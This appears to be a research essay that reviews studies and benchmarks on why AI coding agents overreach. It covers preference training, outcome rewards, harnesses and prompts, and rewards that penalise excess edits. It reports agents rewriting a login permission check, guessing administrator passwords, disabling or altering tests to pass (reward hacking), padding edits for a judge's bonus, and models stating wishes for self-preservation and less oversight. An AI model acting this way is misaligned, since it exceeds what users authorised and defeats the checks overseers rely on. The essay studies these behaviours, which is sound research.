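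This is evidence that a developer can unintentionally change a model's behavior by adding one preference signal to a mix. It is weaker evidence that a *small* signal can do so, because OpenAI didn't publish how much weight each signal had. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. The company also didn't identify the primary signal, which may itself have come from human preferences.

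OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a randomized comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A developer who tracked only pass rates and user ratings could similarly miss a growing footprint, especially if users rate the result without reading the changes.

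### Training on what users accept

Code editors provide a more direct test because users accept or reject each change. These decisions record what people want, although they don't compare two responses.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its autocomplete model on them. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $a$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

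$$0.75a - 0.25(1-a) = a - 0.25$$

so showing it pays only when the chance is above 25%. The same arithmetic works for any threshold $t$, with rewards of $1-t$ and $-t$. Users decide which suggestions are worth showing, but the developer decides how sure the model should be before it interrupts them. The real reward also accounted for the size of each suggestion. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

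GitHub took a less direct approach with Copilot's next edit suggestions, which predict a developer's next change to a file. It trained the model against a grader, a large language model with written criteria for unhelpful edits, and revised those criteria as new problems appeared. After developers complained of too many suggestions, it added more examples where the right action was to do nothing. The table shows how each release changed from the model it replaced. The last column multiplies the first two changes to roughly estimate the change in how many suggestions users accepted.

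| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In the Cursor release and the May Copilot release, the model did about a fifth less and users accepted about as much as before. Most of what disappeared was work nobody wanted. Other changes to the models may have contributed, and autocomplete is an easy case because the user sees each edit before it takes effect and no unit-test reward favors showing more edits. GitHub also found that some developers wanted fewer interruptions while others wanted the model to jump in continuously, so a single model can match only some of them.

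There is also some evidence from an agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor also trains the agent in simulated coding environments. In a randomized comparison with an earlier version, the newer version's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

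At one point, Cursor's agent learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wanted the agent to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward never made asking too often worse than editing, so the rate of editing fell sharply until the company changed the reward. A reward built from users' responses did reduce how much an agent changed, but it went too far. Jackson and colleagues attribute the fall to a quirk in the reward function and give no figure for it, so the episode doesn't show that users wanted fewer edits.

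As agents work for longer between messages, user feedback will start to resemble an outcome reward. Jackson and colleagues expect users to give feedback less often and to judge a complete result when they do. For example, an agent might fix a bug but also rewrite the parser and delete a file. A user who accepts the result may never notice the deleted file, but their acceptance would reward all three changes.

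### When judges prefer more work

Human preferences can also break ties in favor of agents that make more changes. A judge with the usual bias towards wordy answers may prefer a longer list of completed changes, and outcome training would not penalize the extra changes as long as they still passed.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, and that this could favor a large number of short, simple suggestions. When GitHub trained a newer model for quality, relevance and helpfulness, an early version wrote longer completions with too many comments, so GitHub penalized unnecessary commentary. GitHub didn't say how much of the newer model's reward came from human judgments, so the extra length and comments may have come from scoring errors rather than human preferences.

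Padding also appeared during training of the unified Copilot model. Its developers tried giving a bonus for responses with several edits if an AI judge rated the response at least 0.7 out of 1. The median number of edits per response rose from 1.33 to 1.41, and models learned to add meaningless edits, such as trivial comments, to get the bonus. Presumably some of the padded responses satisfied the judge. The developers compared nine versions trained with the bonus to nine trained without it, but the versions also differed in other ways, so the developers drew no statistical conclusions.

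These cases show how an agent could learn to do too much from a reward for apparent thoroughness, but not that today's agents learned it this way. People who look at the code itself may prefer agents that do less, and in at least one experiment human judges preferred smaller patches.

### Stated goals and actual behavior

Researchers had earlier made a similar criticism of preference training, but about what models say. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write 154 sets of test questions. In one, a model had to say how it felt about a company's plan to switch it off and redesign it, choosing between "I feel fine about the plan" and its opposite.

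Preference training made models more likely to say they wanted instrumental subgoals, which help with almost any goal, such as staying in operation or having less human oversight. Hubinger, one of the researchers, notes that the reward model often favored the more agentic answer even more strongly than the trained model did. Across 53 behaviors, the trained model went against the reward model's preference only once, which is good evidence that models pick up the preferences of the reward model they are trained on. But models without preference training already gave agentic answers, so that training can't have been the only source. Preference training also made models more agreeable and less likely to endorse Machiavellian statements.

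Anthropic then tried using a model instead of people to judge answers. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote principles against five traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. One model produced pairs of answers to questions about those traits, and another picked the better answer in each pair according to a principle. A reward model trained on these choices penalized statements of the traits much more reliably than reward models trained on human feedback did.

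They also replaced the specific principles with general ones about what is best for humanity but kept the same questions and answers. The new reward model did nearly as well on some traits, but when the statements involved an AI insisting on its own identity, it scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. Only the principles had changed, so they must account for the difference. When the researchers trained an assistant with a reward model based on the general principles, it expressed less desire for power than a comparison model. This shows that written instructions to a judge can change what a model says, but the judge here was an AI, so the result doesn't show what human judges would prefer.

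Neither study measured actions. Kundu and colleagues stress that they claim only that models produce sentences about desires, not that models have them. They study these sentences because an AI's written reasoning could one day guide real decisions. Perez and colleagues likewise wrote that stating such goals isn't dangerous in itself but suggests that models may act on them. An agent that doesn't want power could still delete the only copy of a password file while tidying a directory because it mistook the file for trash. A reward model that penalizes talk of power would have no obvious effect on that mistake.

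More recent work complicates the idea that preference training is decisive. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested saved versions of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 76 prompts designed to elicit instrumental reasoning, with another model judging the responses.

| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
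| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After DPO | 38.2% |
| Early in outcome training (step 200) | 46.1% |
| After outcome training | 11.8% |

The rise after DPO fits the earlier finding, but it is weak evidence. Of the 26 prompts where the verdict changed, 18 moved towards instrumental reasoning, and a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.08. DPO pairs also don't have to come from human judges. The later fall is harder to reconcile with the tie-breaker argument. If outcome training didn't change unscored habits, the figure should have stayed near 38%, but it fell below its starting level.

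One explanation is that the calculation above gives each action its own adjustable number $\theta$, whereas a real model uses the same weights for everything. Training it to solve mathematics problems can therefore change how it answers unrelated questions. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that outcome training may have narrowed the model's responses to the reasoning patterns that earn rewards. Their absolute figures are uncertain, since a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of verdicts on average and 55% at step 200. Their study, too, assessed text rather than actions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a habit from preference training will survive outcome training just because no test measures the habit.

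### What this view predicts

If human preferences decide an agent's footprint, that footprint should change when the judges' instructions change, even if the tests stay the same. The outcome view doesn't predict this. A developer could test the prediction by training two copies of the same agent on the same tasks, with the same tests and harness. One copy's judges would be told to choose the run that left the project in better shape, and the other's to choose the run that changed only what the user asked for. Both groups would have to see every change, including deleted files. Kundu and colleagues made a comparison of this form, but they used an AI judge and answers to questions instead of agent runs.

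If preferences decide the footprint, the first agent should rewrite more working code and upgrade more libraries than the second, at a similar pass rate. If the outcome view is right, their footprints should be similar. How often the agents retry hard tasks would be a poor test of the two views, because extra attempts raise the pass rate, and both agents would probably learn to make them unless the preference term had a large weight.

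Even if the two agents differed, it would be unclear whose preferences caused the difference, because the developer wrote the instructions, just as Cursor chose the 25% threshold for its autocomplete. Training a third copy on the choices of ordinary users, with no instructions about footprint, would show whether people reward restraint without being told to.

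## The case that instructions and the software around the model matter more

The experiment with differently instructed judges would keep the prompt and the harness the same for every copy of the agent. People who hold the third view think this leaves out the larger influence. They cite evidence that the same model, without further training, does much more or much less depending on its instructions and what the software around it allows.

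A harness affects the footprint in two ways. It supplies much of the text the model reads, including standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the result of each step. It also determines which of the model's requested actions actually happen. For an optional action such as deleting an old file,

$$P(\text{deleted}) = P(\text{requested} \mid c) \times P(\text{allowed} \mid \text{requested})$$

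where $c$ is everything the model has read so far. Training determines how the model responds to $c$, but users and harness developers choose $c$ and the permissions afterwards. In an invented example, an agent asks to delete a stale-looking file in 20% of runs. A harness that carries out every request deletes it in 20% of runs. If the harness asks the user first, and the user refuses nine times out of ten, the figure is 2%. If the user writes "leave old files alone" and the agent then asks in only 1% of runs, the permission setting hardly matters.

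### Removing the statement of scope

Qu and colleagues measured both influences with a benchmark called OverEager-Gen. Each of its 500 harmless tasks contains at least one trap, an action the user hasn't authorized but an eager agent might take. In one task, the user asks the agent to make a failing login test pass. Claude Code did so by rewriting the permission-checking function to let everyone through. A program, rather than an AI judge, searches the record of each run for such actions. The researchers made about 7,500 runs with four harnesses and six models.

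They first ran a smaller experiment on 76 tasks, each in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt included a block of text stating what the agent was authorized to do. Claude Code, running the Chinese model GLM-4.6, overreached in none of the 76 tasks with the block and in 13 (17.1%) without it. Removing the block raised the rate from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, another Chinese model, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6.

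The researchers picked those 76 tasks by hand, and the effect was much smaller in the full benchmark, which also varied the wording, files and traps. There, GLM-4.6 in Claude Code overreached in 14.4% of tasks with no stated limits and 11.8% of tasks with explicit ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Results on the smaller set also varied between runs. When the researchers repeated it with a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the block was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. Stating the scope probably helps, since all three models improved, but 17 points is close to the largest effect one should expect.

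### One model in four harnesses

Three of the models ran in all four harnesses: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. OpenHands had the lowest rates, between 0.2% and 4.5%, while rates in the other three ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. Agents in OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than those in the other harnesses, so their restraint didn't come from leaving tasks unfinished.

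Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to permissions, because OpenHands tends to stop and ask whereas the others let the agent continue. But they had turned off interactive confirmation, including in OpenHands, to run the agents unattended. Confirmation prompts therefore can't explain the gap in these runs, though differences in standing instructions, tools or rules for ending a turn might.

The same researchers describe a second benchmark in *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It covers four harnesses and five models, with 500 runs for each of the 20 pairings. Agents overreached in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. The rate ranged from 4.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI to 57.2% for GLM-5 in OpenHands. The harness accounted for 56.1% of the variation that the researchers' statistical model explained, and the choice of model for 20.8%. The remaining 23.1% came from their interaction, meaning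 that the effect of changing the harness differed between models.

Sonnet 4.6 appears in both benchmarks, and its results are hard to reconcile:

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 in OverEager-Gen | Sonnet 4.6 in SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands went from the most restrained harness to the least, probably mainly because of the scoring. SNARE counts any run that adds or deletes a file as overreach, even if the user would have been happy with the change, so a leftover scratch file counts as much as a deleted backup. The researchers think this rule catches damage that the traps miss, but it also seems to flag ordinary work. In two scenarios whose text explicitly allowed the extra action, SNARE still counted all 19 pairings that tried them as overreaching.

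SNARE's rates are also higher than users would normally see. An algorithm directs more runs to the kinds of task that have already produced overreach, and the prompts add pressure, such as a false claim that the request came from a senior executive. One added line is "Feel free to clean up anything else", which a reasonable agent could take as permission. The harness makes a large difference in both benchmarks, but neither is a good basis for calling one harness safer than another.

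### When the right change is none

Instructions have a clearer effect when the task needs no work. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repair tasks, and applied the correct fix before the agent started. The agent could add tests or comments, but any change to the working code counted as a failure. Five models in four harnesses made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

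For two of the models, the researchers kept the harness the same and tried four prompts. The "plain" prompt was only the bug report. "Edit" added a sentence asking the agent to edit the codebase. "Reproduce" told it to reproduce the bug and then fix it. "Abstain or fix" added that if the bug was no longer there, the agent should report that and leave the code alone. The table shows how often the agent made no code changes. The last two columns cover 150 tasks where the existing fix was wrong, so the agent should have made changes.

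| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6, bug fixed | GPT-5.4 mini, bug fixed | Sonnet 4.6, fix was wrong | GPT-5.4 mini, fix was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Edit | 56.5% | 36.5% | – | – |
| Reproduce | 65.5% | 47.5% | – | – |
| Abstain or fix | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 73 of the 200 tasks with the "edit" prompt and in 177 with "abstain or fix". The more cautious prompt didn't make either model noticeably worse at fixing real, untouched bugs. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason raised its rate only slightly, from 61.5% at the lowest setting to 65.8% at the highest.

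The agents often found that the bug was already fixed and edited the code anyway. Gloaguen and colleagues had another model label what Sonnet 4.6 did from the records of its runs. Sonnet recognized that the bug was already fixed in 79.5% of runs with the "reproduce" prompt and 81.0% with the "abstain or fix" prompt. But it left the code alone in only 65.5% of runs with "reproduce", compared with 80.5% with "abstain or fix". The difference was mostly that the second prompt made stopping an acceptable result.

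The last two columns weaken the case for prompting as a solution. When the existing fix was wrong, the cautious prompt made agents less likely to change it, and GPT-5.4 mini solved only 2.9% of those tasks, down from 5.3%. Under every prompt that was tested on both sets, the agents left broken code alone at least as often as correct code. The 150 tasks with wrong fixes were probably harder than average, because a weaker model had already failed at them. But the agents seem to have been poor at telling a good fix from a bad one, and the prompt changed how willing they were to edit both kinds.

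### Giving the agent a way to stop

The harness also affects how persistent agents are. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 solvable repair tasks and broke the environment in one of twelve ways. In one, the agent can't write to the source folder, and only someone with higher privileges can change that. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, marks the step at which the agent has seen enough to know that it needs outside help. It contains 19,371 runs from eight models, each limited to 80 steps.

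When only outside help could fix the problem, agents had enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% continued until they ran out of steps. Some guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every unsafe request researchers detected in these runs came after the agent had that evidence.

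The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, along with instructions for using it. The share of runs that used up the budget fell to 6.7%, calls after the evidence fell to 17.5, and the share of runs with an unsafe request after that point fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The original setup had already let agents finish by reporting that their work was unverified, so they already had an honest way to stop. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of its instructions, and a sentence in the prompt might have had some of the same effect.

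The tool made some agents stop too soon. In ten runs, an agent submitted an empty patch because of a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

The effect also varied by model. Kimi K2.5's rate of running out of steps fell by 73.3 percentage points. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely ran out of steps, but it used the new tool in only 19.7% of runs where it needed help. Chen and colleagues therefore gave that model a harness that detected signs of a blocked task and reminded the agent to consider what it could still do. On a separate set of tasks, the share of blocked runs where it asked for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. When a script removed the obstacle in response to a request, the agent could continue, and its success rate on blocked tasks rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Its results on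 ordinary tasks barely changed.

### The reply: prompts work on trained habits

People who emphasize training can accept all of these results and reply that a prompt selects among habits the model already has. The same offer of help, for example, changes Kimi's behavior much more than Qwen's. On this view, the third factor is how users bring out the habits that training produced.

The benchmarks support part of this reply, because models differ even in the same harness. In Codex CLI, GLM-4.6 overreached in 13.5% of OverEager-Gen runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 5.4%. The largest gap Qu and colleagues report between models in one harness is 15.9 points, between Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 in Claude Code, but the Sonnet figure is doubtful. They report 14 critical-severity actions for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, but also that 8.8% of its runs contained at least one. In 500 runs, that would be 44 runs and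 therefore at least 44 such actions. The Sonnet figure may rest on fewer runs than the paper states.

The finding that the harness matters more than the model also depends heavily on which harnesses are in the sample. When OpenHands is left out of the published SNARE rates, the three remaining harnesses average between 11.2% and 16.1%, a spread of about five points, while the five models average between 5.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) and 20.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), a spread of about 15 points. Removing the most unusual harness favors the counterargument, but it does show that the 56.1% figure isn't a general measure of how much harnesses matter.

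*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader test with 263 pairs of tasks. In one version, the agent should do the job, and in the other, a single change gives it a reason to refuse or ask, such as a contradiction in the request or a failed tool. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back.

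Liu and colleagues mostly ran each developer's models in that developer's own harness, so comparisons between developers mix the effects of the model and the harness. But when they swapped harnesses for four models, the gap between how well the models acted and how well they held back remained. Comparisons within one harness are more informative. In Google's harness, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally good at acting when they should, at 91.7% and 90.5%. When they should have held back, Flash did so 43.6% of the time and 3.1 Pro 65.4%. Most of that difference must come from the models themselves, though the cause could be their size or pretraining as easily as their post-training.

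### What the benchmarks can tell us about training

The five benchmarks compare finished models, prompts and harnesses. None of them varies the training signal, so they can't show whether outcome rewards or human preferences created the habits that a prompt brings out.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that always require a change, and there is a plausible mechanism. Repair tasks of the SWE-bench kind include a test that fails at the start, so an agent that submits no changes never passes. By the earlier formula for optional actions, outcome training on such tasks always pushes the agent away from leaving the code alone. The researchers didn't test whether that lesson carries over to bugs that someone has already fixed. A judge who prefers a patch to a message that no patch is needed could teach the same habit. A habit of always editing also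 doesn't fit the results on wrong fixes, where agents usually made no changes even with the plain prompt.

Chen and colleagues similarly blame over-persistence on training agents to complete tasks. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never ran out of steps on tasks that needed outside help, even without the new tool. If they were also trained with completion rewards, as seems likely for coding models, those rewards don't always cause over-persistence.

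The benchmarks are more useful as evidence against the idea that a model has one characteristic footprint, which proponents of both training views can slip into assuming. GPT-5.4 mini left fixed code alone 52 percentage points more often under one prompt than under another. Unless every version of a model gets the same prompts in a training experiment, researchers could easily mistake the effect of a prompt for an effect of the reward.

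A developer could use these benchmarks to study training by running them on versions of one model saved before and after each stage, as Alparslan and colleagues did for written reasoning. Testing several prompts at each stage would help, because training can change both how much the agent does by default and how far it follows an instruction to do less. An agent that overreaches on a plain request but reliably stops when told to needs a better default. Better prompts won't fix an agent that ignores the instruction.

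## Experiments that train with and without a penalty on extra work

Several research groups have trained copies of one model on the same code-repair tasks, changing only the reward, and then measured how much code each copy edits. Others have penalized agents for each tool call.

### Measuring needless edits

The most detailed study is *When Models Edit Too Much*, by Tongyao Zhu, Wei Hern Lim and Min-Yen Kan of the National University of Singapore. Half of the 400 smallest fixes in its main benchmark change a single token (a name, number, keyword or symbol), and none affects more than two lines.

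For a buggy program $C$, the smallest fix $G$ and a model's repair $M$, the excess edit is

$$E(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

Here $d$ is the Levenshtein distance (the number of edits) in tokens, divided by the token count of the longer program. Comments and formatting don't count. For example, if a function has 100 tokens and the smallest fix changes one of them, a repair that makes only that change has an excess of 0. A repair of the same length that changes 21 tokens has an excess of 0.21 − 0.01, or 0.20. The researchers average the excess only over repairs that pass the tests, so a model gets no credit for failing with a small edit.

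To check the measure against human judgment, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model wrote them. Where the majority had a preference, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of pairs and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. The measure is less reliable for detecting needless work. One reviewer examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess and found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were legitimate alternative fixes and 4 were unclear.

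### A reward that ranks some working fixes below failure

Zhu, Lim and Kan then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on 4,141 programs with between one and ten injected errors each. The model attempted each program 16 times, and each attempt earned

$$r(M) = \begin{cases} 0.1 - E(M) & \text{if the repair passes the tests} \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

| Repair | Reward |
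|---|---|
| Passes, no excess | 0.10 |
| Passes, excess of 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Passes, excess of 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Passes, excess of 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Fails | −0.20 |

A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore earns less than a repair that doesn't work. On the main benchmark, GPT-5.5's passing repairs had an average excess of 0.299 when the prompt didn't ask for small edits, so a typical one would earn barely more than a failed repair under this reward.

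The penalty can also outweigh a large difference in pass rates. Suppose a model can patch a bug with no excess and pass the tests 60% of the time, or rewrite the function with an excess of 0.2 and pass 80% of the time. Patching earns $0.6 \times 0.1 - 0.4 \times 0.2 = -0.02$ on average, and rewriting earns $0.8 \times (-0.1) - 0.2 \times 0.2 = -0.12$. This reward therefore favors patching, while training on tests alone would favor rewriting.

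To see what each part of the reward contributed, the researchers trained separate copies of the model with different rewards and tested them on 400 programs containing types of error absent from training.

| Reward | Repairs that passed | Average excess | Added code complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Tests and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

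Adding the penalty cut the excess by about three-quarters compared with training on tests alone. The pass rate was 4.7 points higher, although the difference is only 19 programs out of 400 and could be chance. In models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the excess fell steadily through training while pass rates held or improved. At least on this task, rewarding the model for passing tests didn't cancel the penalty's effect.

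The researchers attribute the high pass rate under the edit-only reward to their data, which they built so that a correct solution is one with minimal edits. That can't be the whole explanation, because returning the buggy program unchanged is the smallest edit and always fails. The edit-only reward must have either penalized failures as well or measured the distance to the correct program.

### Imitation, ranked pairs and small adapters

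The same study compared four ways to teach small edits. The first row of the table below shows a model trained to imitate the smallest fixes. For the next two methods, the starting model attempted each repair eight times, and a program ranked the passing attempts by their distance from the correct program. One copy of the model was trained to imitate the three best attempts. Another was trained with DPO on pairs that favored the best passing attempt over the worst. The last column shows the change in score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test on which the starting model scored 32.6%.

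| Training | Passed, familiar errors | Passed, new errors | Excess, new errors | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the smallest fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Imitating its own best attempts | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| DPO on ranked pairs | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning with the penalty | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

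The model that imitated the smallest fixes learned to reverse the errors it had seen but was of little use on others. Its excess was tiny, but this was measured only on the minority of its repairs that worked. DPO matched reinforcement learning on pass rate but left almost twice the excess, and the model trained with it lost some general programming ability. Reinforcement learning used 16 attempts per program, compared with eight for DPO. When it also used eight, its excess was 0.030, still lower than DPO's, and its pass rate was 76.3%.

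The researchers also trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model while its original weights stay fixed. The smallest adapter hardly helped, leaving an excess of 0.166. One 64 times larger, though still small next to the model, reached 0.051, nearly the same as training all the weights. Zhu, Lim and Kan conclude that minimal editing is mostly a stylistic preference rather than a new coding skill. If so, later training might remove it as easily as this training added it. Researchers could check this by continuing to train the restrained model on tests alone and measuring whether its edits get larger again.

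Training also made edits smaller on real bugs. The researchers tested the models on Defects4J, a collection of bugs that human developers made in Java projects, using only bugs whose fix lay within one method. The 4-billion-parameter model's edits shrank from 51.9 tokens to 35.3, and its pass rate hardly changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. The 14-billion-parameter model's edits shrank from 40.3 tokens to 34.5, and its pass rate went from 14.9% to 14.5%. The models had trained on artificial errors in Python, so this is decent evidence that they learned something more general than how to undo those errors. But they repaired so few bugs that we can't conclude much from this about a model good enough to use.

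### Do edits grow when only the tests count?

The tests-only copy had an excess of 0.189, but the published comparison has no row for the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether training on tests made the edits larger. An earlier write-up by the same researchers put the untrained model at 0.169. If that figure comes from the same test, training on tests alone increased the excess by only 0.02. The paper also gives 0.089 for the untrained model in another experiment, but those programs had just one injected error each. With the smallest adapter, which probably changed the model very little, the excess was 0.166 and the pass rate was 73.8%, both close to the tests-only figures. So the model probably over-edited before training, and training on tests alone changed that little. Most of the gap between the two rewards came from the penalty reducing edits.

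By contrast, the model in *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) rewrote programs from scratch after training on tests alone, even though every prompt told it to correct the code and "not rewrite everything from scratch". The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older Alibaba model. The training set contained 22,000 buggy Python programs that people had submitted to programming contests, each with a human-written fix. After training, the model's edits were far larger than the human ones.

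In one example, a contestant's program had two mistakes: it stored the result of a Python sorting command that returns nothing, and it used the wrong symbol for powers. The model trained on tests replaced the whole program with a different calculation, which was also wrong. A model trained to imitate human fixes corrected the power symbol but missed the sorting mistake. A third model corrected both mistakes and kept the contestant's method.

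That third model had a reward with two factors. Damani and colleagues trained a second model, called a discriminator, to tell human-written fixes from the repair model's own passing fixes. They multiplied its verdict by the test result:

$$R = \mathbb{1}\{\text{the fix passes the tests}\} \times D$$

$D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the fix. A failed fix gets no reward however human it looks, and a working rewrite gets little if the discriminator recognizes it as a model's. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and edit sizes closely matched the human ones. The copy trained on tests alone reached about the same accuracy but made different edits. Training on the discriminator's score without the tests kept edits small but didn't improve accuracy.

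The discriminator learned whatever distinguished the two sets of fixes, with no explicit rule about edit size. Its training continued as the repair model changed, so a habit that became common in the model's fixes also became easier to detect. Developers therefore don't need to write a formula for every kind of overreach. However, the repair model copies what the human examples contain, and contestants patching their own programs may have had little reason to tidy the code.

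In another experiment in the same paper, a model had to solve number puzzles by filling in a solution file, and to return a test file unchanged. When the researchers rewarded only passing tests, the model learned to alter the test file, which is reward hacking rather than ordinary overreach. Multiplying the reward by the discriminator's score reduced the rate of such changes to about 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, even though a tenth of the example solutions also cheated. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, the usual safeguard, left the rate above 96% at every strength the researchers tried. The discriminator received only these two files, though, so it would have missed a change made elsewhere.

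### The same training run with a small penalty

*QiMeng-PRepair* provides a cleaner test of outcome-only training. It trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on Python and Verilog repairs, with and without an edit penalty. Both versions used the same data, number of steps and settings. The paper made its training data by prompting a model to insert bugs into correct programs and keeping a varied selection of the buggy versions that failed the tests.

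The table shows the percentage of repairs that passed the tests, then the percentage that passed and were no larger than the reference fix.

| Model and language | Before training | Tests only | Tests and edit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4 / 36.7 | 68.4 / 8.5 | 68.7 / 68.1 |
| 7B, Python | 86.3 / 60.7 | 89.8 / 47.4 | 91.2 / 81.6 |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9 / 34.1 | 47.9 / 18.6 | 52.6 / 37.4 |
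| 3B, Python | 53.8 / 33.7 | 80.5 / 34.3 | 79.1 / 68.0 |

Training on tests alone cut the share of the larger model's working Verilog repairs that were as small as the reference fix from 64% to 12%. This share fell in all four comparisons, including 3B Python, where the share of all repairs that were this small looks flat only because many more repairs passed. After training on Python with tests alone, a model also did worse on Verilog, which it hadn't trained on. Its pass rate fell from 57.1% to 48.8%, and its rate of smallest fixes fell from 36.4% to 10.9%.

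The penalty that prevented this was small. A correct repair earned 1, minus up to 0.05 depending on how its edit size compared with that of the other correct attempts at the same program. An edit one standard deviation smaller than average earned 0.987, and one a standard deviation larger earned 0.963. A failed repair earned 0, far less than any correct repair, however large its edit. The penalty applied only when at least 80% of the attempts at a program had passed.

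This fits the calculation from the case for human preferences, in which a weak second signal determines the choice between runs that all pass. The 7B Python experiments support it. With no penalty, 47.4% of repairs passed with the smallest fix, compared with 81.6% with a maximum penalty of 0.05. Raising the maximum to 0.25 lowered that share to 77.9% and reduced the overall pass rate from 91.2% to 88.8%. Applying the 0.05 penalty to every program, whatever its pass rate, made little difference.

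In one of the four comparisons, the 3B model on Python, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passed was 88.4% after training on tests alone and 81.1% with the penalty, although the chance for a single attempt was nearly the same. The penalized model's attempts had probably become more alike. An agent using that model would gain less from retrying.

Nearly every working repair by the 7B model on the Verilog test was also the smallest one, but this result may hold less well for bugs that people write. The researchers made the test by prompting models to insert bugs into programs from the same collection that supplied the training programs, so the 7B model may have learned what inserted bugs look like.

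### Why the studies disagree

The tasks are one possible explanation. Outcome training favors rewriting only if, at that point in training, rewriting passes more often than patching. A contestant's program may use a muddled approach, and a model that has seen many contest problems may find it easier to write a new solution than to find the mistake. There is less reason to start again when the bug is a single wrong token, as in *When Models Edit Too Much*. But *QiMeng-PRepair* also used injected bugs, and its models' edits still grew, so the kind of bug can't be the only cause.

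Another difference is that both studies that found large growth started from Qwen2.5 models, whereas Zhu, Lim and Kan started from the newer Qwen3. If Alibaba trained Qwen3 more heavily on outcome rewards, it may already have learned to do extra work before the experiment began. That would explain its high starting excess, but none of the studies tested this.

The most likely explanation is that the tests-only copy in Singapore learned very little. Its pass rate of 73.5% was almost the same as that of the copy with the smallest adapter, and a model that has barely changed won't edit very differently. Damani and colleagues' outcome-trained model gained about 15 points. But pass rate is a crude guide to how much a model has changed. The 7B model in *QiMeng-PRepair* gained only 3.5 points on Python from tests alone, yet the share of its working repairs that were as small as the reference fix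 fell from 70% to 53%.

Differences between the measures would also exaggerate the disagreement. A repair one line longer than the reference fix fails the strict test in *QiMeng-PRepair* but adds almost nothing to an average excess. This can't explain the whole disagreement, because edits in that study eventually exceeded 60% of the length of the buggy program.

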